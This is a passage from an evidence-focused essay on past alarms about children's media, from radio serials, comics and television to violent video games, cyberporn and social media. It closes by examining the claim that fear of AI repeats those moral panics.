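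Martin's confidence fits the main finding of *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, that people with personal experience of a technology are less inclined to believe it corrupts the young. So people can be calm about a technology simply because it is familiar, just as others are alarmed simply because it is new, and neither reaction is evidence of how it affects children. Martin did think a thriller might harm the occasional listener who was already mentally ill, which a study of only the average child would probably miss.

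Some people who funded research on radio did not fear it. Malherek describes how in 1936 John Marshall of the Rockefeller Foundation, an amateur radio enthusiast, approached Hadley Cantril, a social scientist at Princeton, about setting up a research project on the medium. Cantril had just written a book with the psychologist Gordon Allport on how radio was creating a "new mental world". This differs from Orben's cycle, in which politicians pay scientists to deal with a panic.

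Radio thrillers are a fairer test of the parents' fears than comics, because they stayed on the air. Children were still listening to them in 1948, fifteen years after the complaint about frantic parents appeared in print. Nobody seems to have followed these children into adulthood to see whether the heavy listeners became more nervous than they would have been anyway, so a modest harm could have gone unnoticed. But Preston described an addiction that gripped more than half of children and was very hard to break, which should have left many visibly damaged adults. Instead, worry about radio died away. Children probably did have nightmares after frightening programmes and then ask for more, but the prediction of widespread ruin was very likely a false alarm.

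### Comic books

Lillenthal (1948) observed in *The Children's Hour*, a column in Harvard's student newspaper, that the campaigners had concentrated on comics and films rather than radio. He thought it was harder to get a tolerant public excited about radio because it was "sexless", though he considered children's radio serials just as full of grotesque material. If he was right, alarm over each medium depended partly on how easily a campaigner could shock people with it, and was a poor guide to which medium was most dangerous.

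Josette Frank (1949), who was on the staff of Gruenberg's organisation, the Child Study Association, expected that parents would eventually accept comics, films and radio and "learn to use them as we have learned to use books". She asked how these entertainments might benefit children as well as how they might harm them.

Five years later the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham made the case against comics in *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), a book that reached far more people. He attacked "crime comic books", by which he meant any comic that depicted crime, whether it was set in a city, the Wild West, a jungle, outer space or the world of supermen. Superman comics therefore counted, since Superman spends much of his time catching criminals. A category that broad makes it hard to learn which comics, if any, do harm, because it groups a gruesome murder story with a cowboy adventure that includes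 a bank robbery.

Wertham argued that the "chronic stimulation, temptation and seduction" of comic books contributed to many children's maladjustment. He had studied comics of all kinds and drew on children he met through his clinics. Clinical work can show how a particular child got into trouble and what part a comic may have played. It is much weaker evidence that comics increase delinquency, because a clinic psychiatrist mostly sees children who already have problems. When comics are popular, most troubled children will have read some, just as many troubled young men owned *Werther*. Wertham would have needed to know how many children read the same comics and never went to a clinic.

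Wertham answered this sort of objection with an analogy, which Orben quotes. When a pest attacks a plant, he wrote, a good gardener doesn't look for the cause in that plant alone but sprays the whole field. The point has some force, since parents would not want to wait for proof before removing something that might poison their children. But spraying has drawbacks too, and Wertham assumed that comics were the pest, which was the question in dispute.

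Wertham's readers were mostly convinced. The sociologist C. Wright Mills praised the book in the *New York Times* as a service to the public. Orben says it was instrumental in bringing about laws restricting comic books. In 1954 the publishers also adopted an industry code and set up an office to check comics against it before publication. In 2012 the researcher Carol Tilley published a critique of Wertham's methods.

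Orben notes that adolescent aggression remained a major problem after the restrictions on comics, and that people went on to blame it on video games, song lyrics and YouTube. This is evidence against the view that comics were the main cause. Comics could still have had some effect, because aggression might have been worse without the code, or changed for unrelated reasons. Wertham's evidence was too weak to support his confident conclusion, even if some comics did harm some children.

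### Television and violence

Television took up even more of children's time than radio had. American children reported spending about ten hours a week on all media in 1934. Fifty years later they spent 14 hours and 40 minutes a week on television alone, according to figures Orben cites. Politicians were also worried about teenage violence, and it was natural to suspect a link with television.

Psychologists began to study media violence in earnest in this period. Dennis attributes the change to the arrival of television and to social learning theory, which emerged in the early 1960s and holds that people learn how to behave partly by watching others. This theory implies that violent programmes should make viewers more violent, whereas catharsis theory implies that they should make viewers calmer by letting them discharge their aggression. Experts may therefore have been reassuring about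 radio and worried about television partly because theory had changed, and not only because the two media differed.

The psychologist Hilde Himmelweit and two colleagues published a large study of children and television in Britain. At about the same time, Schramm (1961) published another, *Television in the Lives of Our Children*, based on three years of research in ten communities in the United States and Canada, and called the British work excellent. According to Orben, Himmelweit's team showed that television did not make children more aggressive and did not dominate their lives. Yet a media task force that reviewed the evidence for the US government concluded that violence on television was "one major contributory factor" in the violence of American society.

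These conclusions conflict less sharply than they appear to. Himmelweit studied British children, who watched British programmes in a less violent country. The task force also said only that people must consider television when they try to explain violence, and did not estimate how much violence would disappear if the programmes changed. A small effect, or one confined to a few children who were already aggressive, could be consistent with both conclusions. But Orben is right that high-quality evidence was lacking, and the task force could not justify the word "major".

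Later critics of television sometimes treated the lack of good evidence as a reason to keep issuing warnings. In 1989 an editorial in *Pediatrics* warned professionals not to play down television's influence "simply because the literature does not contain straightforward, statistically validated research". A harm can exist before anybody has measured it, but the same argument could be made about a harm that doesn't exist. By then researchers had evidence that television's effects varied a great deal and depended on what a child watched, and Orben says critics routinely dismissed this evidence.

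Children who watch a lot of television differ in other ways from children who watch little, and a researcher can never be sure of having allowed for every difference. The same problem made Preston's results hard to interpret. One way around it is to find a reason for watching that has nothing to do with the child, much as Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz to study printing. Broadcasting suits this method because stations open in some towns years before others and hills block signals. Similar families may therefore differ in what they can receive because of where they happen to live, and comparing them is more trustworthy than comparing keen viewers with reluctant ones.

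### The microphone and the demagogue

While parents complained about *Buck Rogers*, other people were thinking about how radio would affect politics, and some were extremely hopeful. In the same volume as Gruenberg's essay, Glenn Frank, president of the University of Wisconsin, called the microphone "the deadly enemy of the demagogue".

He estimated that two thirds of an old-fashioned orator's appeal lay in tricks of voice and posture that worked on a packed crowd but would sound ridiculous to somebody sitting quietly at home. He argued that politicians would therefore have to speak simply and accurately, and that voters would become more critical. Glenn Frank also hoped that radio would unite the country. Athenians could gather to hear Pericles in person, and now an American leader could speak to the entire nation at once. Other commentators of the time feared this unity. *What I didn’t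 grow up with is dangerous* mentions a panic, now faded, that radio would create a single mass culture in which nobody dissented.

His essay appeared in January 1935, when Adolf Hitler had been chancellor of Germany for two years. A few pages later in the same volume, Louis Kirstein wrote that the Depression had already shown, in parts of Europe, how effectively radio could destroy democracy by rallying desperate people behind a "Führer". He repeated a story about a South American revolutionary who had seized power and then lost it, and who said he had remembered to take the arsenals but "forgot to grab the radio".

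Kirstein admired President Roosevelt's radio broadcasts after the government closed the banks in 1933, which explained the closure to frightened people and brought thousands of letters and telegrams to the White House. He thought democracies and dictatorships could both use radio well. This was a better forecast than Frank's, which assumed that listeners could laugh at a demagogue and turn the dial. They can only do that if another station is broadcasting something else, and a dictator can make sure that none is. But Kirstein relied on news rather than a study. Germany also had mass unemployment and a weak government, and he could not work out how much of democracy's collapse there was due to radio.

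The worst known case came almost sixty years later. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the station RTLM urged its Hutu listeners to help kill the Tutsi minority and broadcast the names and whereabouts of people to hunt down. A United Nations tribunal later convicted one of its founders, Ferdinand Nahimana, of inciting genocide. The number of deaths the broadcasts caused is hard to establish because soldiers, militias and local officials were organising massacres at the same time.

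These harms differed from the ones that worried Preston and the frantic parents. The parents feared that companies trying to sell cereal or soap would accidentally harm children with fiction. The propaganda was aimed mostly at adults, claimed to be true, and came from people who intended the result. Cleaning up the serials would not have prevented these harms, because the danger came from the people who controlled the transmitter.

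RTLM also endangered people who did not listen to it. A mother could protect her son from *Buck Rogers* by switching off the set, but a Tutsi family could not protect itself from RTLM that way while the neighbours were listening. Researchers in the 1930s and 1940s used inventories and lie detectors to measure how programmes affected the people who heard them, so they could not have detected harm that listeners did to others.

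## Video games, the internet and social media: the cases still in dispute

People who fear violent video games mainly fear that players will harm others. After the massacre at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, politicians and journalists suggested that the killers' games had helped prepare them for it, and people have said the same after many mass shootings since. Psychologists have studied violent games far more thoroughly than anyone studied crime comics. They still disagree about the games' effect on players, but the effect in dispute is much smaller than the one the public feared.

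### Violent video games

*Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010), by the psychologist Craig Anderson and his colleagues, combined the existing studies and concluded that violent games are a cause of aggressive behaviour and make players less empathetic. One psychologist said the work was "nailing the coffin shut" on doubts. The psychologist Joseph Hilgard, on his blog Crystal Prison Zone (2017), puts the effects at a correlation of about 0.2. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. Squaring the correlation shows that violent games statistically account for about 4% of the differences in aggression between people.

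Hilgard and two co-authors reanalysed the same data and found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find no effect go unpublished. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, explain that correcting for it reduced the effects overall, and that the bias was especially strong among the studies Anderson's team had rated highly. The estimate from surveys of players stayed at about 0.21.

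Another weakness of the experiments is that researchers can score aggression in many ways. In the most common laboratory test, participants compete in a reaction-time game and choose how loud a blast of noise to give their opponent. Przybylski and Weinstein note that researchers have used the test in more than 125 papers and scored it in more than 155 ways. A researcher who can pick a scoring method after seeing the results will often find one that shows an effect, even without meaning to cheat.

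Blasting someone with noise is also very different from violence, and a short laboratory experiment can't show what years of play do. Other researchers have therefore followed children over time and controlled for their initial aggression. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression*, pooled 24 such studies with more than 17,000 participants. They found a standardised effect of about 0.11, or 0.08 after controlling for everything else the studies had measured. An effect of 0.08 means that if two children start out equally aggressive, and one is an average player while the other plays more than about five in six of their peers, the heavier player would later be 0.08 standard deviations more aggressive. Hull told Scientific American that the effect was "relatively small" but "not inconsequential".

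Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships*, repeated the exercise with 28 samples and about 21,000 young people. They got 0.06 and concluded that there was no substantive link. The two teams roughly agree on the number but disagree about what it means. Drummond's team had decided in advance that anything below 0.10 was too small to matter. They acknowledge that one reviewer argued for a threshold of about 0.04, under which the same result would have supported a link, while another argued for 0.2.

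A better reason to doubt the link is that it shrinks as the methods improve. In studies that followed more of the recommended practices, such as using official ratings of a game's violence instead of asking the children, Drummond and colleagues found an effect of 0.012, indistinguishable from zero. If the harm built up over time, studies that followed children for longer should have found a larger effect, but they did not. Papers that cited no contrary research reported an average effect of 0.114, against 0.032 for the rest, which suggests that researchers tend to find what they expect. But the team did not plan its comparison of the best studies in advance, so its own analysis had some of the flexibility it criticizes.

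Przybylski and Weinstein tried to remove that flexibility by fixing their analysis in advance. They asked 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds which games they played, looked up the official ratings, and asked a parent or carer how the child had behaved over the past month. They found no link between the games and the behaviour. With that many participants, they were very unlikely to miss a correlation of 0.2 but had only about an even chance of detecting one of 0.06. Their result is therefore strong evidence against Anderson's estimate but much weaker evidence against Prescott's.

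Researchers were still arguing about violent video games in 2026. In 2024, three Czech researchers had published a study of adolescents that found little sign of harm from the games, and two critics reanalysed the data and called the conclusion unwarranted. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) replied in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* that the critics' scores for the games did not match the raw data. They also complained that defenders of the main theory, that exposure to violence raises aggression, now treat positive, negative and null results alike as support for it. When an effect is this close to zero, small choices in the analysis can determine whether researchers find it.

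The American Psychological Association (APA) has been more careful about violent games than most of the people who quote it. An APA task force linked the games to aggression but found too little evidence to link them to criminal violence (Rhodes, 2015, *Violent games*). *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* reported difficulty reproducing the analysis behind that conclusion, and found a negligible relationship between violent games and aggressive behaviour. The APA revised its position in 2020. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour*, it still saw a small, reliable association with outcomes "such as yelling and pushing", but said that attributing violence to games was "not scientifically sound".

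*The APA's Welcome New Statement on Video Game Violence* (2020), published by Technology Liberation Front, a blog opposed to political interference with the internet, welcomed this as a change of course. The change was smaller than the blog suggests, since the APA had not blamed games for violent crime in 2015 either. *Why We Need to Return to the Question* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, corrects the many journalists who reported that the APA had found no link with violence. The APA had said only that there was "insufficient scientific evidence" of a causal link.

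The fear that games turn ordinary teenagers into killers looks like a false alarm. Youth violence in the United States fell steeply after the mid-1990s while games became nearly universal. The fall had other causes, but a large effect of games would have been hard to miss. In 2011 the Supreme Court found the evidence of harm too weak to justify laws against selling violent games to minors. Whether games make some children slightly more likely to shove a classmate is still an open question. The NYU centre is worried instead about extremism in online games. In a survey it commissioned, 51% of people who play games online with others had come across extremist statements while playing in the previous year. A study that relies on the rating on the box would miss these statements because they come from other players.

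### Cyberporn

The first major alarm about the internet concerned pornography. Time's cover story of 3 July 1995, on "cyberporn", was based on research that Marty Rimm had done as an electrical engineering undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. According to 21stC's *Cyberporn study*, the Georgetown Law Journal gave the work credibility by publishing it. Time reported that 83.5% of the digitised images on Usenet newsgroups, the public discussion boards of the day, were pornographic.

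Internet users immediately criticized the study. R Street Institute's *The 'cyberporn' scare of 1995, and the early Web's corrective power* recalls that Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compared the study to surveying the adult bookshops of Times Square and applying the results to Barnes & Noble. Donna Hoffman, a professor at Vanderbilt University, told The Spokesman-Review, "It was a bad study." *Census and Property* cites an estimate that pornography made up about half of 1% of all internet communications. That figure and Rimm's could both be roughly right, because most of what people sent over the internet was text, so a large share of the pictures could still be a tiny share of the traffic.

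Hoffman had raised her doubts before the story came out. EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes* criticises Time for not telling its readers about them, and points out that a study supposedly the first of its kind could hardly show a trend towards more extreme material. Elmer-DeWitt, the journalist who wrote the story, came to agree with the critics. In *Finding Marty Rimm* (2015), he calls it by far the worst story of his 35 years at Time's publisher.

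Senator Charles Grassley used Rimm's figures to justify a bill. But the Senate had approved a different measure in June 1995, before the cover appeared, so Rimm's study did not start the legislation. That measure became part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which made it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" material to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. The Supreme Court struck down those provisions in June 1997, in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*. The justices thought the law would suppress much speech that adults were entitled to, because most people who published online had no practical way to check a reader's age.

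Rimm's study was bad and its statistic misleading, but the alarm over online pornography was not entirely false. Child pornography online was a real problem, as Philip Jenkins came to accept. Ordinary pornography also became far easier for children to find than it was in 1995, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. Researchers still dispute how much pornography harms the teenagers who see it.

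People who worried about children online in the 1990s mostly feared that children would encounter strangers or material from strangers. Orben's summary of their concerns lists inappropriate content, the promotion of violence and child exploitation. They said little about cruelty from classmates, constant comparison with peers, or feeds designed to be hard to put down. Those worries came later, with new services, much as the witch-hunting manual came after the first complaints about printing. Section 230 survived the court case over the Communications Decency Act and turned out to be the Act's most important part. It protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. This protection helped the social media companies grow, and lawyers suing them now have to find a way round it.

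### Social media and teenage mental health

The best-known case against social media is *The Anxious Generation* (2024), by the American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In the US government's annual survey, the share of teenage girls reporting an episode of major depression more than doubled between 2010 and 2021, and other Western countries recorded similar trends. Haidt blames the change on children spending their time on smartphones instead of playing with friends. He thinks social media especially harms girls, through lost sleep, fragmented attention, less time with friends and constant comparison with others. Among other measures, he proposes keeping children off social media until they are 16.

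The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that she and hundreds of other researchers had searched for the large effects Haidt describes and mostly found no associations, or small and mixed ones. Studies that followed young people over time, she wrote, tended to suggest that those who already had mental health problems used the platforms more. She worries that blaming social media will distract people from other causes of distress, such as poverty, violence and discrimination.

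Much of the dispute concerns the size of a correlation. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. They found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being, and that its negative association with well-being was only slightly stronger than that of eating potatoes. The 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, the same as Drummond's figure for violent games. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that this average mixes boys with girls and social media with television. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at 0.15 to 0.2.

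If social media use and unhappiness both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.06 means that about 52% of the heavier-using half of teenagers fall in the unhappier half, compared with 48% of the lighter users. At 0.2, the split is about 56% to 44%. A parent couldn't predict much about a particular child from either correlation, but differences this small could still matter across millions of teenagers if social media caused them.

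Such correlations would probably be small even if social media did real harm. Family, genes, friends and illness all affect a teenager's mood, so no single habit is likely to explain much of it. Teenagers are also bad at estimating how long they spend on their phones, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Averages combine harm to some teenagers, such as a girl whom strangers torment about her weight, with benefits to others, such as a lonely boy who finds friends who share his interests. A correlation can also overstate the harm, because unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones for distraction.

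Haidt also objects that surveys compare individuals when the harm falls on whole groups. If a school's social life moves online, isolation may harm a girl without an account as much as distraction harms her classmates, so a comparison between them will show little difference. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found some support for the idea that users feel trapped. American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, give it up. However, students may be wrong about what would make them happier.

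Facebook's gradual rollout let three economists measure its effect on the mental health of a whole group. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges one after another over the next two and a half years. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the arrival dates at 775 colleges with a large national survey of students' health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not have it yet. This comparison, which researchers on radio never had, would cancel out anything that affected students everywhere, such as the economy or the news.

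After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations. The economists estimated that this was about 22% of the effect of losing a job. More students also said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The effects were stronger among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus.

This study is the best evidence that social media has harmed the mental health of a whole population, but the effect is modest. A shift of that size among all teenage girls would raise the prevalence of a condition from 12% to about 14%, far less than the doubling that Haidt wants to explain. Haidt can answer that the Facebook of 2004 had no endless feed and ran on desktop computers, and that a 12-year-old is more vulnerable than a student of 20. Both points are reasonable, but they also mean that the study cannot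 be used to estimate how much harm today's platforms do to 12-year-olds.

Later research has not settled whether social media harms mental health. Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, paid more than 35,000 American users to leave one of the two platforms before the 2020 election. Those who stayed off for six weeks felt slightly better than those who left for only one week, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The participants were adults, and their friends were still online. In early 2026, a University of Manchester team that had followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years reported no evidence that heavier use of social media led to more anxiety or depression later.

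Researchers reviewing the evidence have agreed most easily on cautiously worded claims. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in December 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. In 2025 Valerio Capraro and colleagues asked more than 120 researchers to judge 26 claims about phones, social media and young people. Over 90% accepted that teenage mental health had declined in several Western countries and that use of phones and social media is correlated with attention problems. Odgers could accept both statements and still disagree with Haidt about what caused the decline.

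### A ban and two verdicts

Governments have begun to act while researchers still disagree. Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a University of Newcastle study that surveyed 408 adolescents before the law took effect and again three months after. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using the restricted platforms. Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16, to whom the law does not apply.

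Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, published its first evaluation of the country's social media ban for under-16s in July 2026. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share using any platform, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. Holt (2026) covered the same data under a more negative headline, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, and added that children's use of AI chatbots had not changed significantly.

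The platforms had mostly not enforced the age limit. In *More than 80% of kids still using social media despite ban*, Lisa Given of RMIT University notes that more than half of the 803 children in eSafety's survey said no platform had asked them to confirm their age. Another 18% said a platform had wrongly judged them to be over 16. Given also reports that, as an unintended result, more parents were now unaware that their child had used social media. The government plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million.

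These evaluations measure whether the ban keeps children off the platforms, and so far it mostly doesn't. They can't show whether social media harms children. If quitting improved a child's mental health by 0.1 standard deviations and 4.4% of children quit, the national average would rise by about 0.004 standard deviations, which is too little for a survey of 803 children to detect. The ban hasn't tested Haidt's argument about groups either, because most children's friends are still on the platforms.

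In the United States, the pressure has come from juries. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta, which owns Instagram, and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman named Kaley through negligent design. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's child exploitation laws. Both companies said they would appeal the Los Angeles verdict. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn it in June.

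Because of Section 230, the Los Angeles jurors had to ignore the content Kaley had seen and consider only product design, including endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that her lawyers did not need to prove that social media caused her troubles, only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life, and YouTube's data showed that she spent about a minute a day on its short videos. FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the defence also questioned whether "social media addiction" is scientifically valid.

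The jurors heard weeks of testimony and learned much more about Kaley's life than any survey could record. But they were not unanimous, and they were deciding about one person. Like Wertham's clinical cases, Kaley's can't show how common such harm is. Jurors also decide whether a company behaved badly, and a company may have ignored warnings about its product even if the average effect on teenagers is close to zero.

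### Neither a false alarm nor a true one yet

Nobody can yet say whether the alarm over social media is justified. There is decent evidence that social media makes some people somewhat unhappier, so the alarm is not baseless. But Haidt's larger claim, that phones and social media are the main cause of the rise in teenage depression, requires an effect several times bigger than the best studies have found, and those studies mostly concern adults or an early version of Facebook. Settling the matter would take evidence on young teenagers whose whole circle of friends leaves social media at once, and no such evidence exists. Britain, France, Spain and several other countries are now moving towards age limits of their own. If these countries enforce the limits and start at different times, researchers could compare the countries much as Braghieri and his co-authors compared colleges.

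If Haidt is right, people who dismissed him by citing radio and comic books will have drawn the wrong lesson from that history, and the list of supposed false alarms will include a serious harm that people failed to act on in time. If Odgers is right, social media will be a strong recent example of adults blaming a new medium for troubles that have other causes, and governments will have cut some lonely teenagers off from their friends for little benefit. The harm may also prove serious for a minority of children and negligible for most. In that case, the warning about vulnerable children will have been correct but the warning about a ruined generation will not, so a single verdict on social media would be wrong about one of them.

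## The view that fear of AI is the same panic again

Some people think we can already judge from earlier panics how seriously to take the fear of AI. The best-known statement of this view is *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay by Marc Andreessen, who helped create an early web browser and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He writes that every important invention, including electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, has set off a moral panic. He describes these panics as a social contagion that convinces people the invention will ruin the world or their society. *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

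Andreessen has a lot of money at stake. Guzman (2023) points out in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* that AI is central to many of the startups he invests in. Andreessen wants governments to let AI companies build as fast as they like. His claims need checking for the same reason as those of the friar who copied manuscripts for a living.

### How the argument works

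The argument starts from old newspapers, which Feifer and his collaborator Louis Anslow spent years reading for Pessimists Archive, their project on forgotten fears of inventions. They found, for example, an 1890 report that Philadelphia had banned phonographs from a city park because they might injure people's ears. Feifer concluded in 2018 that people have little idea what an innovation will do in the long term, and that its impact is "almost never as bad as predicted".

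Proponents of this view then explain why people would be alarmed by an invention whether or not it was dangerous. Feifer thinks people expect a new thing to destroy whatever it affects, when the two usually coexist. They also mistake a change of habit for a loss, so a parent who grew up making telephone calls may think that a child who texts has stopped communicating. Other people are protecting their income. When umbrellas appeared in England in the mid-eighteenth century, the drivers of horse-drawn cabs, who did their best business in the rain, called them effeminate.

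The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, published a more systematic version in 2023, *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro). It adds that elites dislike inventions that let ordinary people make or enjoy things, that professional critics of technology raise money and sell books by finding dangers, and that frightening headlines attract readers. Grady and Castro combine these causes in a "tech panic cycle" with four stages:

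- Trusting Beginnings: few people know about the invention, and critics warn of harms they can't yet point to.
- Rising Panic: threatened industries, politicians and journalists repeat the warnings until only the most outrageous get attention.
- Deflating Fears: people use the invention and see that many of the fears will not come true.
- Moving On: the invention is ordinary, and the critics have found a newer one.

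They placed generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures or music on request) in the second stage and advised legislators not to pass laws aimed at it until the fourth.

If the argument is right, the present fear is little evidence of whether AI is dangerous. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast may still detect fires, but its ringing alone is not a good reason to call the fire brigade. The argument works even if some past warnings were correct, as long as people have been about equally likely to raise the alarm over harmless inventions and harmful ones.

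The view is strongest on causes, since hardly anyone doubts that age, habit, money and the need to attract readers affect what people fear. Its claim that the predicted ruin never came is weaker, as the Reformation and Rwandan radio show. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 argues that many of the warnings came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and people did stop reciting epic poems from memory. Still, algon33 thinks the inventions were worth it, but adds that those who gave the warnings might look at our lives and disagree.

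### Old complaints and new ones

Some parallels are very close. Thamus feared that writing would make pupils seem wise without being wise, and teachers now fear the same of students who hand in a chatbot's essays. The composer John Philip Sousa predicted in the 1900s that recorded music would ruin singing as an accomplishment. More recently, artists have protested that image generators will devalue human creativity.

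Complaints about floods of bad text are just as alike. Grady and Castro quote the *Leicestershire Mercury* of 1847, which called the multitude of books "a great evil" and deplored a "fever for writing". In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* ran an article on how AI-generated text was "poisoning the internet". The 1847 complaint is older than Grady and Castro realise. The same words appear in English editions of the table talk of Martin Luther, who owed much of his success to the printing press.

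Freethink's *Louis Anslow* lists an article in which Anslow offers a 1912 American attempt to ban fake photographs as a lesson for people who want to regulate AI-manipulated images.

Newspapers have long blamed new media for harm to young and vulnerable people. In 1884 the *Boston Globe* reported that two 14-year-old boys had run away from home after reading dime novels, which were cheap adventure stories. The *Courier-Post* blamed sentimental novels for the suicide of a 16-year-old girl whose father had forbidden her the attention of young men. When the *Brussels Times* reported that a man had killed himself after talking to a chatbot, Grady and Castro treated the report as another instance of the same claim. They are right that one death can't establish a cause. But unlike a novel, which is the same for every reader, a chatbot replies to the person in distress, so we can't infer what chatbots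 do from the history of novels.

Sousa also worried about false companions. In 1906 he asked whether a mother who owned a phonograph would still sing her baby to sleep or leave the job to "machinery". Andreessen's promise that every child will have an AI tutor offering "the machine version of infinite love" is close to what Sousa feared. Mothers went on singing lullabies, and Sousa eventually let people record his music. However, a phonograph could only play a song back, while the tutor Andreessen describes would answer the child.

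People who insist that this time is different sometimes don't know about these precedents. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against social media, said in the film *The Social Dilemma* that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared, but Grady and Castro easily found newspapers from the 1800s and early 1900s that claimed bicycles drove people insane.

Still, people choose pairs like these because they are alike. The pairs show that a complaint has been made before, but not how often such complaints come true. They also leave out the fear that people will lose control of AI systems, which has no close parallel in the history of novels or phonographs.

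### Electronic brains

The nearest precedent for fears about control is the reaction to early computers. Andreessen writes that the present panic is "not even the first for AI" and links to Pessimists Archive's *The original AI doomer*, which is about the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In the 1940s newspapers called the first computers "electronic brains". Wiener predicted in *Cybernetics* (1948) that such machines would devalue routine mental work as the industrial revolution had devalued manual labour.

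Speaking to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in late 1959, Wiener began with the writer Samuel Butler, who had predicted in the 1860s that machines would out-evolve people and rule over them. Wiener warned that machines might act so quickly that people would notice a mistake too late to stop it. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping about him headed "Machines That Think Held Evil". By 1964 other researchers were issuing warnings too, according to Kahn's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024).

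The reassurances are nearly as old as the fears. In 1960 Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose program had learned to play checkers, replied to Wiener that a machine has no will of its own and produces only what people have put into it. Andreessen similarly calls AI "math – code – computers", built and controlled by people, and thinks it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

Wiener does not fit this view well, though. He was a pioneer of the field, so unfamiliarity with computers does not explain his alarm, and he had no older trade to protect. The machines that worried him most, which learn and act faster than people can follow, barely existed in 1959, so the quiet decades afterward did not test his warning about them. His fear about jobs was tested when computers took over an enormous amount of clerical work, and the mass unemployment he expected did not occur.

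### Coffee and typewriters

The bluntest version of the argument comes from the technology writer Daniel Jeffries, who compares AI to coffee in a post with more than 800,000 views. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *AI #45*. Jeffries writes that kings and queens shut down coffee houses because they saw them as breeding grounds for revolution, that powerful leaders in parts of the Islamic world condemned coffee as an intoxicant, and that people later forgot the dispute. He expects the same to happen with AI, and thinks that within a decade children who have grown up with it will wonder what the fuss was about.

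Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award in computing for his work on neural networks, has also compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee, algon33 reports. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher and an investor in AI companies, compares them to fears about typewriters. He argues that the world would be much poorer if "Typewriter Doomers" had persuaded governments to allow only safe typewriters. Ng has also praised Pessimists Archive and wondered whether today's statements about human extinction will end up on its website.

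Jeffries may well be right that people will get used to AI, but people also get used to harmful things, as they did to cigarettes. Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, adds that the rulers had reason to worry about coffee houses, where people did help to organise revolutions.

### Who holds the view now

Andreessen has not visibly changed his mind. In January 2026 his firm reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast episode in which he expands on the essay.

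LeCun still uses the historical argument, but he now relies on other arguments too. In February 2023 he praised a talk on the "inevitable moral panics" over new technology (LeCun 2023). More recently, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, he compared resistance to AI with the Catholic Church's and Ottoman Empire's efforts to hold back the printing press, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. The Church is a poor example, since its leading figures welcomed printing at first. LeCun has acknowledged in an interview that print led to two centuries of religious conflict in Europe, though he doubts anyone now thinks it did more harm than good.

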